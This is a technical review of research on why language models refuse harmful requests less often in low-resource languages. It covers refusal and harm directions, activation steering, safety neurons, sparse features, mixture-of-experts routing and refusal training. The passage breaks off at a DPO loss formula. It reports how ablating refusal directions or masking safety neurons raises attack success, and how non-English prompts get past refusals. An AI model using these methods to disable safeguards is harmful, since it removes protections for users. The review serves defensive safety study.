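The unmodified models are a more useful comparison than the earlier methods, because CAST did slightly worse than no steering and AdaSteer did much worse. AdaSteer's selectivity of 6.8 is also largely due to the new training data, since it averages about 29 with the data its developers released. Compared with no steering, the new method raised refusal of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, which still leaves about a third unrefused, and raised refusal of harmless requests from 9.9% to 12.7%.

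The true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than reported. Human annotators checked 600 responses and disagreed with 32 of the automatic judge's 146 refusal labels. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed, so the gains did not come from general damage to the models.

When the classifier had no examples from the target language, Llama refused fewer harmful requests than it did with no steering, in all six languages. The removal step probably explains this, because a harmful prompt that the classifier misses loses whatever score it had.

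Aziz and colleagues also calibrated the classifier in one low-resource language and tested it in another. For Gemma, this worked about as well as calibrating in the test language (an F1 score of 0.908 against 0.912). Qwen's score was slightly lower (0.792 against 0.843), and Llama's was much lower (0.628 against 0.804). A developer might therefore calibrate the classifier once for the whole group of languages with Gemma, but would need examples from each language with Llama.

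### Weak separation or a failure to act

Wang and colleagues attribute models' failure to refuse harmful requests outside English to a weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues call that account incomplete, because they find a clear separation in many languages where the model still doesn't refuse.

The disagreement comes partly from how the studies measure separation. Wang and colleagues use the silhouette score, which can be low even when a threshold separates two groups almost perfectly. The smaller-gap language in the invented example fits both descriptions. Its separation is weak, with a gap half the size of the English one, yet 96% of pairs are in the right order and the model doesn't act on that order. If enough of the order survives, a few dozen examples may be enough to repair refusal. Otherwise, the model may need more training in the language.

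*Minionese* takes a middle position. It also treats refusal as a threshold, and it uses "subthreshold activation" for cases where a harmful request produces a harm signal too weak to trigger refusal. It classifies most failures as mixed, with a weakened but usable harm signal and a refusal signal below the threshold. In the lowest-resource languages, it finds that the harm signal itself collapses, and its harm probes perform close to chance. These classifications depend on a threshold of 0.95 for all three models, although their activations differ widely in scale.

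Aziz and colleagues take their harm direction from the last token of the prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether models recognize harm but fail to act on it. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that token group by whether the model refuses, so the scores may measure how close the model is to refusing. A high AUC would then mean that harmful requests bring the model closer to refusing than harmless ones do. That fits the threshold account but doesn't show that the model recognized the harm at an earlier stage. Repeating the measurement at the last token of the request would help show whether it did.

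*Minionese* measured a harm signal at the end of the request and a refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Across languages, the two signals had a correlation of +0.53 in Qwen2.5 7B, but −0.68 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.79 in Aya Expanse 8B. If a weaker harm signal simply produced a weaker refusal signal, all three correlations should be positive.

The best evidence that a model can detect harm and fail to act on it comes from Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They tested Sarvam-30B in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The model is designed for English and Indian languages and writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each language, they computed a harm direction from the prompts and a separate refusal direction from answers that refused or complied. At layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90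 with those of the other languages. The harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in every language.

Harmful requests were 37.4 units from harmless ones in English and 22 to 25 units in the Indian languages. This fits a shared direction that is activated less strongly in those languages. Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at layer 10 while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. The refusal rate for harmful requests was 93% when the harm direction was added at layer 8 and 29% at layer 14.

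Sarvam reasons mostly in English even when the request is in an Indian language, so the added direction may work through that English reasoning. A model that answers directly in Hindi might respond differently to the added direction. Sarvam's developers also built it for these languages, so the result is weak evidence of how a general model handles Amharic.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

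The strongest challenge to Aziz and colleagues is that their harmless prompts differ from the harmful ones in topic, length and style as well as in harm, so a direction could separate the two sets without representing harm.

Balani and Panda (2026) tested this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* by training classifiers on English activations and applying them to nine other languages. In one version, they contrasted AdvBench with Alpaca, both of which Aziz and colleagues also used. In the other, they used XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones on the surface, as a question about killing weeds might. The table shows AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B.

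| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Results for Aya Expanse 8B were similar. In Amharic, the English-trained classifier does little better than guessing when it can't rely on topic and style. If Aziz and colleagues' classifier has the same weakness, no threshold would let it reliably separate harmful from harmless requests among such prompts, and the repair would often make the model refuse harmless requests.

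Balani and Panda checked whether poor translation could explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the English originals about equally well after translation back into English, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The check may miss errors that change whether a prompt looks harmful. If a translator renders the "kill" in "kill the lights" with a word that only means killing a living thing, the prompt looks harmful in the new language, but translating it back could still restore the original English.

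Telugu and Amharic words break into many tokens, and once the analysis controls for tokens per word, the link between a language's resources and its drop in AUC is no longer statistically significant. But Hindi words break into about as many tokens as Amharic words in Qwen, and Hindi's AUC fell far less.

The two versions of the test used different layers as well as different prompts. Balani and Panda chose the layer where each classifier worked best in English, which was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 of 28 for XSTest. Late layers do more language-specific processing, so an English classifier may transfer worse to other languages there, regardless of what it detects. Balani and Panda also describe all the XSTest prompts as safe, including those in the harmful group. This is probably an error in the text, since XSTest's contrast prompts are unsafe.

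A model may also distinguish harmful from harmless requests in a language where an English-trained classifier does poorly, because it may represent the distinction along a different direction there. *Minionese* trained a separate probe in each language, using harmless prompts that differ from the harmful ones only in the harmful phrase. Its AUCs were at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource languages, a group in which it does not include Swahili. Models may therefore encode harm in Swahili partly along directions that they do not use for English, as the hypothesis of a shared part plus language-specific parts predicts. Balani and Panda could test this by training their classifier on Swahili and Amharic activations.

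The problem also affects English. Balani and Panda cite an experiment by Schwarz in which difference-in-means probes had AUCs above 0.99 when the harmful and harmless prompts were unrelated, but only 0.59 to 0.69 when each harmless prompt matched a harmful one in topic and form. Aziz and colleagues also use difference-in-means, so an AUC of 0.85 in Khmer may reflect the subject of a request more than its harm. The same could be true of the higher AUCs in English.

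### Reading information and using it

Even a probe that passes these tests would show only that a researcher can tell from the activations whether a request is harmful. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of probing. A model might encode that a request is about weapons because this helps it predict the next word, even if no later layer uses that information to decide whether to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar case, in which later computation never uses information left over from earlier processing.

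Experiments have found that information a probe can read from a model's activations does not always affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing certain tokens' activations changed the model's answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined sparse features in a language model instructed to answer truthfully or deceptively. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the answers much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

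Aziz and colleagues also intervened on the direction they probed. In the high-resource languages, removing it at the best layer cut refusal to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the models use it in those languages. In the low-resource languages, adding the direction raised refusal. This shows that a large increase along the direction can trigger refusal, but not whether the smaller scores the model produces on its own have any effect. A better test is to remove the direction on low-resource requests that the model refuses. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, removing the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance with Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%. Most of Gemma's refusals in Yoruba therefore seem to rely on the shared direction.

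Native speakers' reading of the answers gives a different kind of evidence. Oppong and colleagues describe a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, and conclude that the model understood the intent but did not route it to refusal. The answer is good evidence that Mistral understood the task, but it doesn't show whether anything in the model's activations marked the task as harmful. In the same model, a probe trained on English often labeled Swahili requests unsafe, even though the Swahili and English difference vectors pointed in somewhat opposite directions. The probe was evidently detecting something other than the signal that English refusals use.

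The threshold account doesn't explain every failure to refuse. If weak scores were the only problem, adding enough of the direction to a request would always produce a refusal. In Amharic, the calibrated classifier labeled 83.6% of harmful requests to Qwen as harmful, and the method added the direction to all of those. But 52.1% of all harmful requests received the direction and still got no refusal.

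Aziz and colleagues found the same on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or checked. When they added the direction to every prompt, without a classifier, refusal rose from 6.0% to 71.5% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 92.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 62.4% in Llama. Better classifier thresholds therefore could not fix the remaining failures, which were much more common in Qwen and Llama than in Gemma. In those cases, a later step may be missing or may work differently across languages.

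Some of these requests may not have received a harmful answer either, because the judge was told to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, and Qwen writes Amharic badly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested directly whether models understand what a request is for. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Larger models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in the same languages. If a small model answers a request it doesn't understand, a few alarming words in the request could still be enough to raise its harm score.

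## Neurons, sparse features and experts shared between languages

A direction in the residual stream is the sum of what many parts of the model write there, so two languages can share a direction without sharing the parts that produce it. Suppose five neurons push the activation along r when a harmful request is in English, and five other neurons do so when it is in Korean. The two refusal directions have a cosine of 1, although the languages share no neurons. Two languages can also use the same neurons but have different directions. If two neurons write along perpendicular axes, and English activates them at strengths 3 and 1 while Korean activates them at 1 and 3, the cosine is only 0.6.

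The difference matters most for training. In the first case, ablating r would end refusal in both languages, but retraining the English neurons would not change refusal in Korean. Researchers have therefore looked for shared parts among neurons, sparse autoencoder features and the experts of mixture-of-experts models.

### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They use "neuron" to mean one row of a query, key or value matrix, or one column of an output matrix, in the attention layers. These layers move information between tokens.

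They scored each neuron N by switching it off and measuring how far the model's output vector moved:

I(N) = average over x of ‖f(x) − f_N(x)‖

Here f(x) is the output for input x, and f_N(x) is the output without the neuron. They computed each neuron's score on 802 jailbreak queries paired with refusals, and again on 1,000 ordinary queries paired with normal answers. In every layer they took the top 3% of neurons on the jailbreak queries and discarded those also in the top 3% on the ordinary ones. The remaining neurons are the language's safety neurons. A language's shared safety neurons are those that are also English safety neurons, so each language has its own shared set, and a neuron common to Korean and Thai but not English is in neither set.

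The researchers then masked these neurons and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, as judged by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points this rate rose on two test sets.

| Model and test set | All of a language's safety neurons masked | Only those shared with English masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 25.9 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 36.8 | 6.3 |
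| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 36.0 | 5.7 |

Masking the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than 3 points, so the safety neurons do matter for refusal. But masking only the safety neurons shared with English had between a sixth and a little over a third of the effect of masking all of them. The two effects would be equal if, as Zhang and colleagues claim, the other languages had no defense of their own and relied strictly on the shared neurons.

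The two columns are not quite comparable, because the first averages over all seven languages and the second leaves out English. But English can't explain the gap. Even if masking had raised Llama's attack success in English to 100% on AdvBench-x, the seven-language average of 67.0% after masking means the other six languages would still average (7 × 67.0 − 100)/6 = 61.5%, up from 34.3%. The shared neurons' 6.3 points are therefore at most 23% of that 27-point rise. The same calculation for Qwen gives an upper limit of 70%.

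These fractions don't measure how much each group of neurons contributes. If refusal has a threshold, removing part of the mechanism may have little effect even if removing all of it has a large one. Either group could also compensate for the loss of the other. It would help to mask only the unshared safety neurons, and separately to mask a random sample of a language's safety neurons as large as its shared set, but the study reports neither test. If the shared neurons are the bottleneck that Zhang and colleagues describe, masking them should do more damage than masking the random sample.

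Their other argument is that languages with more safety neurons, and with more shared ones, have lower attack success rates. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, found a similar correlation across ten languages in a Qwen model that also reads images (−0.81 when the risk came mainly from the image, −0.70 when it came mainly from the text). But the neuron counts in *Who Transfers Safety?* are puzzling. In English, 94.7% of the neurons that matter most for ordinary queries also matter most for jailbreak queries, compared with 91.0% in Bengali. If both lists hold the top 3% of neurons, removing the overlap leaves 5.3% of the jailbreak list in English and 9.0% in Bengali, so Bengali should have more safety neurons than English, not fewer.

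### A larger effect with another kind of neuron

In *Safety Kernel*, a later study by an overlapping group, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that shared neurons account for most of the effect. They studied the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and defined a neuron as one number in the output of a projection. They scored each neuron by how much more active it is on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, relative to its usual variation. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali) and called those on all six lists the safety kernel.

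The kernel has roughly 1,000 neurons in Qwen3 8B and 1,400 in Llama 3.1 8B. If the six lists were unrelated, the kernel would almost certainly be empty. Masking each language's full list raised attack success on MultiJail by 60.4 points in Qwen and 49.9 in Llama. Masking only the kernel, which has about a quarter as many neurons, raised it by 52.7 and 45.1 points, about 90% of the full effect.

The two studies examine different parts of the model and select neurons differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A neuron has to score high in six languages to enter the kernel, which favors the strongest neurons on every list, so the kernel may matter because its neurons are strong rather than because they are shared. To test which explanation is right, Xie and colleagues could mask the 1,000 highest-scoring Korean neurons, whatever their rank in other languages, and compare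 the result with masking the kernel.

In their training experiment, they compared letting safety training change only the outputs of the kernel neurons with letting it change only those of an equally large set chosen in English. In Qwen, attack success ended at 7.5% with the kernel neurons and 8.3% with the English set. In Llama, it ended at 5.3% and 6.8%. Using neurons shared across six languages therefore worked only slightly better than using neurons chosen in English.

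Random masking can also change attack success a lot in a single language. In Llama, masking random neurons lowered attack success in Bengali from 65.7% to 46.0% and raised it in Korean from 30.5% to 41.0%, although the average over six languages barely moved. Changes this large are a reason for caution about the rises of 6 to 12 points in the earlier study.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether activity recorded in one language works in another. They averaged the kernel's activity while the models wrote refusals in English and Chinese, then added four times this average to the kernel neurons in other languages. Attack success fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the activity's effect therefore carries over between languages, but in Llama it provides only a small part of what refusal needs.

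Sharing may also depend on the languages compared. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of safety neurons two languages share divided by the number found in at least one of them. High-resource languages shared many safety neurons with one another. Low-resource languages shared fewer, both with high-resource languages and among themselves. Amplifying the English safety neurons made answers safer in several languages, but unevenly. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the differences in overlap, since amplification can't help much where a language relies on other neurons.

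Interventions on language-specific parts of a model can also work. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Soteria, a method that finds the attention heads responsible for harmful answers in a given language and adjusts only those. It greatly reduced violations, including in low-resource settings. This result is compatible with shared neurons, because a method that searches each language separately can succeed whether or not other languages use the same heads.

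### Training only the English neurons

If other languages can learn to use the neurons that refuse in English, a developer could improve them all by training a small part of the model. Zhang and colleagues translated their 802 English queries and safe answers into the other languages and trained on all versions together, but changed only the English safety neurons:

θ_new = θ − η (M ⊙ ∇L)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient of the training loss. The mask M is 1 for the English safety neurons and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The table shows average attack success on MultiJail, in percent.

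| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 19.9 | 31.5 |
| English safety neurons, all languages | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Random neurons, all languages | 5.1 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| English data only | 23.5 | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| All parameters, all languages | 8.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 |

The choice of neurons mattered a lot in Qwen, where training random neurons produced almost no improvement. In Llama, training random neurons produced 63% of the improvement on MultiJail and 83% on AdvBench-x, so the multilingual data accounted for much of the benefit. The comparison with training all parameters is weaker than it looks, because that run lowered Gemma's score on a multiple-choice exam from 79% to 13%, well below chance.

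The trained set also seems too large, at 0.51% of Llama's parameters. Attention weights are about 17% of the model, so the top 3% of them come to about 0.5% of the model. Subtracting the neurons used for ordinary queries should leave only about 0.03%. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have trained nearly all of the most important attention neurons, including those the model needs for ordinary text.

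After training, the languages shared more safety neurons with English. Since training could change only the English safety neurons, this increase was likely however the model had produced refusals before. The results for Bengali are stronger evidence, because one version of the training left out Bengali examples entirely. The success rate of Bengali attacks on Llama still fell to 12.8% on AdvBench-x and 15.2% on MultiJail. The starting rates were 66% and 73%, and although the paper swaps them between its tables, the fall is large either way. The training still included five languages besides English, so Bengali may have gained from any of them.

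### Sparse features in eight languages

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, whereas each feature of a sparse autoencoder should respond to only one. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation when active. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared features in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi.

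Upadhyaya and Sikdar started from TechHazardQA, an English set of 7,745 questions about risky uses of technology, and machine-translated it. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was harmful. For each feature, Upadhyaya and Sikdar then computed the mutual information between its activity at the last token of the prompt and this judgment, which measures how much the activity reveals about whether the coming answer will be harmful. In each language and layer, they kept the five features most associated with harmful answers and the five most associated with harmless ones.

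They call the first group harm features and often treat them as harm detectors. But the label describes the model's answer, not the request, so these features are closer to signals that the model is about to comply. Their intervention supports this reading. Switching off the five harm features in Hindi lowered harmful answers from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama and from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen, whereas switching off a detector that triggers refusal would have raised them.

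Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared pairs of languages using Jaccard similarity and a measure based on decoder vectors. With five features per language, Jaccard similarity is 0.11 (1/9) if the languages share one feature, 0.25 if they share two and 0.43 if they share three. For the decoder measure, they took the decoder vector of each of one language's five features, found its highest cosine similarity with any of the other language's five, and averaged the results. This should reveal when two languages use different features that write in similar directions.

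Languages shared almost no safety features in the first third of the layers. In Llama and Gemma, sharing peaked in the middle third. Sharing in Gemma was highest between German and Chinese, whose harmless features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.43 and a decoder similarity of 0.62. In Qwen, sharing peaked in the last third, where Indonesian and Vietnamese had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 and a decoder similarity of 0.75. The features that best predict the answer were mostly in the last third in all three models, so in Llama and Gemma the safety signal is clearest in later layers than those where languages share the most features.

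The decoder measure adds little information for the pairs that share the most features. Indonesian and Vietnamese have a Jaccard similarity of 0.60, which means that they share about 3.7 of their five features. Each shared feature has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the shared features alone give the reported average of about 0.75. The remaining features seem to write in unrelated directions.

### Why English looks isolated

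In the late layers, English shared fewer of its features with the other languages than they shared with one another. Its Jaccard similarity with them never exceeded 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma or 0.13 in Qwen. Upadhyaya and Sikdar take this as a reason to doubt that safety training in English transfers for geometric reasons. But Wang and colleagues ended most refusals in other languages by removing the English refusal direction from the same three models, so refusal must depend on more than the five English features.

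The autoencoders may be part of the cause. Those for Llama and Qwen were trained mainly on the Pile, a largely English text collection. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained only on English represent English structure best and cross-lingual features weakly. Such an autoencoder might have dozens of specialized features for risky English questions and a few coarse ones for everything else. The other languages would then share the coarse features, and English would look isolated even if the model treated all eight languages alike. Translation may also contribute, since only the English prompts were originals and the same program produced the other seven sets.

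Five features are also a small sample of the roughly 33,000 per layer in the Llama autoencoders, 115,000 in the Qwen ones and 16,000 in the Gemma ones. Short lists drawn from so many candidates can be unstable. In one informal test on Gemma 2 2B, a feature that was more active before refusals in English was less active before refusals in Japanese. This may be due to chance rather than a change in the feature's meaning, because about 800 of 16,000 features would pass the usual significance test in English by chance, and most of those would fail it in Japanese. Upadhyaya and Sikdar use far more prompts, so their lists should be more stable. Comparing the top five features from two halves of their English prompts would show how stable the lists are.

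### Safety edits that change the language of the answer

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also measured whether editing safety features changes the language of the answer. They identified the language of each line and computed the share of lines in the language of the question. In one experiment with Vietnamese questions, they switched off the Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones, both for the first 100 tokens of the answer.

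| Model | Decoder similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | Harmful answers, before and after | Change in share of Vietnamese text | Highly fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 26.5% / 20.1% | −0.004 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 9.7% / 7.9% | −0.051 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 19.6% / 15.6% | −0.613 | 64% |

The edit switched much of Qwen's output from Vietnamese to Chinese. In one example, the unedited model answered a harmful question in Vietnamese and the edited model refused it in Chinese. A test that grades only harmfulness would count this as a success, although a Vietnamese user might not be able to read the refusal.

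At this layer in Qwen, the safety features also point partly in the same directions as the features that identify Vietnamese and Chinese, with decoder similarities of 0.45 and 0.47. To test whether this overlap causes the switch, Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the edit with safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features. Most of the side effect disappeared, with the share of Vietnamese text changing by only about 0.01. Harmful answers still fell by 2.4 points, compared with 4.0 in the original edit.

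This control matters because layer 19 is about 70% of the way through Qwen, 60% through Llama and less than halfway through Gemma. Late layers specialize by language, as *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) also notes, and Andrylie and colleagues found that language-specific features influence the language a model writes in. An edit at layer 19 could therefore disturb the language more in Qwen than in Gemma for reasons unrelated to safety. But depth alone can't explain why a second edit at the same layer of Qwen left the language intact.

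The safety effect is harder to interpret. Switching off features associated with harmless answers should, if anything, make harmful answers more common, yet they became rarer in all three models. The judges also counted incoherent answers as safe. After the Hindi edits, only 76% of Llama's answers and 79% of Qwen's were highly fluent, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from incoherent answers.

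Upadhyaya and Sikdar propose that developers use decoder similarity to predict the side effects of an edit before making it. The trend supports this, though not perfectly. When they switched off harm features in Llama on MultiJail, the language shifted least in English (0.04), which had the lowest similarity between safety and language features (0.18). But it shifted more in Chinese (0.23) than in Vietnamese (0.20), even though Vietnamese had the higher similarity (0.47 versus 0.41).

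Amplifying harmless features can reduce harmful answers with little effect on language or fluency. In German, doing so at layer 18 of Llama, where these features have little in common with the German language features, lowered harmful answers from 28.3% to 16.2%. The share of German text fell by 0.06, and 92% of the answers remained highly fluent.

### Harm-related experts in Sarvam-30B

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Each of its last 18 layers has 128 experts and routes each token to six of them. The model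 also has a shared expert that processes every token.

Routing shows which parts of a model handle a prompt. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan found the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether the prompt was harmful. At layer 11, these sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.43 between English and the Indian languages, or about six of ten experts in common. By layer 18, the last layer, the average had fallen to 0.03, or about half an expert in common, slightly below the 0.04 expected for random sets of ten.

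The harm directions are also closely aligned at layer 11, more so among the Indian languages (a cosine of 0.95) than between those languages and English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model shares harm detection across languages but uses different experts to turn it into a refusal. They suggest that this may cause the safety gap, because refusal could fail in one language while still working in the others.

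Much of this pattern is not specific to safety. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared routing for translations of ordinary text in four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. In the last layers, the models sent most tokens of a given non-English language to the same few experts. If Hindi and English text use different experts in those layers, the experts that respond to any topic, including harm, will differ between the two languages.

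High overlap in the middle layers also occurs on tasks unrelated to safety. In *RA-MoE* (2026), the experts that a model used for the same math problems in different languages had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.41, compared with 0.07 for random sets of experts.

Kompella and Mahajan have one piece of evidence that the late separation is specific to harm. They also looked for experts that track a request's category of harm. In the last layer, these experts still overlapped between languages at 0.12, about three times the chance level. Only about two experts in ten were shared, but routing by language therefore doesn't remove all overlap.

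Alternatively, the last layer may have no expert that tracks harm reliably in any language. The prompts came in 100 pairs, each with a harmful request and a matching harmless one. With 200 prompts, an expert unrelated to harm typically correlates with it at about 0.07 in absolute value, and the ten largest of 128 such correlations would exceed about 0.12. A top-ten list could therefore consist entirely of noise, and two such lists would overlap only by chance. Splitting the English prompts in half and comparing the top ten experts from each half would show whether the last layer has stable harm-related experts.

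The overlap measure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token in every language. Kompella and Mahajan found that the shared expert in the last layer helps generate refusals, so the late stage can't be entirely separate for each language.

### Detecting harm and writing a refusal

Sarvam's harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular and are strongest at different depths. Harm is easiest to detect in the middle layers, where the prompt's language is hardest to detect. A probe identified which of the six languages a prompt was in with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18.

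Along the harm direction, the prompts that Sarvam refused and those it answered differed most clearly at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. The total difference between their activations was much larger, growing from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the model forms refusals in its late layers. The low cosine does show that refusing involves much more than a higher harm score.

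Kompella and Mahajan then tested how the harm direction leads to a refusal. They added it at layer 10 during a single forward pass and estimated, at each layer, the log-probability of words that begin a refusal. Compared with no steering, this was 1.7 higher at layer 10, 0.6 higher at layer 14 and 1.3 lower at the output. The model refused most of the harmful requests it had previously answered only when they added the direction again for every new token. They conclude that the decision develops over many tokens, as each one influences the next.

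The contrast may partly come from where they measured. Sarvam reasons before it answers, and the log-probability of a refusal word at the output was −38 without steering, a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The model was evidently not about to refuse at that point, with or without steering. The late refusal direction was also weak, producing a refusal in at most one of five trials when added, whereas the harm direction worked well at the earlier layers.

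To find which parts of the model produce the refusal, they estimated how much each layer's experts and attention contribute to the probability of a refusal word. In the last layer, the experts contributed strongly to refusal (+9.5), and attention counteracted it almost as strongly (−8.9). They tried to strengthen refusal by changing each part, and used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, to measure the damage.

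| Change in the last layer | Previously answered harmful requests that it now refuses | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Attention output cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Output of the experts doubled | 50% (only six prompts, degraded text) | 2.16 times |
| Output of the shared expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 times |

Halving the attention output was the best of these options and made the model refuse only one of 35 harmless requests. Editing only the attention heads that seemed most responsible had no clear effect. The table doesn't separate the languages, so it can't show whether one late adjustment works equally well in Hindi and Tamil. Equal effects in both languages would count against a late stage specific to each language.

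### What recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. The model answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The overlap between languages in harm-related experts was again highest in the middle layers and no greater than chance near the output. Experts in late layers again pushed the model toward refusal while an attention layer pushed equally hard against it, but in this model the two were seven layers apart.

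Intervening had a different effect in Qwen than in Sarvam. Weakening the opposing attention did not reduce fluency in either model, but amplifying Qwen's late experts raised refusal by 24 points, to 59%, before the text broke down. Kompella and Mahajan describe the right angle between the directions for detecting harm and refusing as specific to each model. They ran Qwen without written reasoning, so only the Sarvam results support the claim that refusal takes shape over many tokens.

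### What each study means by "shared"

The studies agree that languages have some safety-related parts in common, but they count different things.

| Study | Two languages share a part when | How much they share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | the same attention neuron is a safety neuron in English and in the other language | Masking the shared neurons has a sixth to a third of the full effect |
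| Xie and colleagues | the same feed-forward neuron is among the top 5,000 in all six languages | Masking the shared neurons has about 90% of the full effect |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | the same sparse feature is among the top five, or two features write in similar directions | From almost nothing for English to over half for some pairs in Qwen |
| Kompella and Mahajan, directions | the harm directions have a high cosine | 0.90 between English and Indian languages at layer 11 |
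| Kompella and Mahajan, experts | the same expert is among the ten most related to harm | Six of ten at layer 11, chance level at the output |

A high value in one row is compatible with a low value in another. Different late experts could write the same refusal direction in Hindi and English, as different neurons do in the English and Korean example. Ablating that direction would then transfer perfectly between Hindi and English even if they shared no late experts. The low overlap of late experts is therefore not evidence against the transfer results of Wang and colleagues. Nor do those results give any reason to expect that training the English experts would help in Hindi.

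Researchers could measure both levels in one experiment. They would select safety neurons using only English prompts, mask them while the model reads harmful requests in Korean, and record how far the activations still move along the refusal direction. If the movement disappears, the model depends on those neurons to produce it in Korean too. If the movement remains and the model still refuses, the model uses the same direction in both languages but produces the movement with different neurons.

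## Training refusal in one language and testing it in others

Ablation and steering act on a model that already refuses, while training experiments test whether refusal learned in one language also appears in others. If prompts in every language activated a single refusal feature equally well, a model that learned to refuse in English would refuse just as often in Slovenian. English training would not change refusal in Slovenian if each language had its own mechanism.

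This test is harder to interpret than an ablation, which removes one known vector. Training can change any weights that help reduce error on the training examples. A model trained only on English examples can learn to refuse harmful requests in any language or only in English, and both rules fit the examples equally well.

### Twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tests whether refusal training transfers among six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Its dataset, RefusEU, pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language, so they are not translations of one another. The dataset has 2,889 training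 examples and 1,400 test requests per language.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. For each request, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(refusal) − Δ(harmful answer)])

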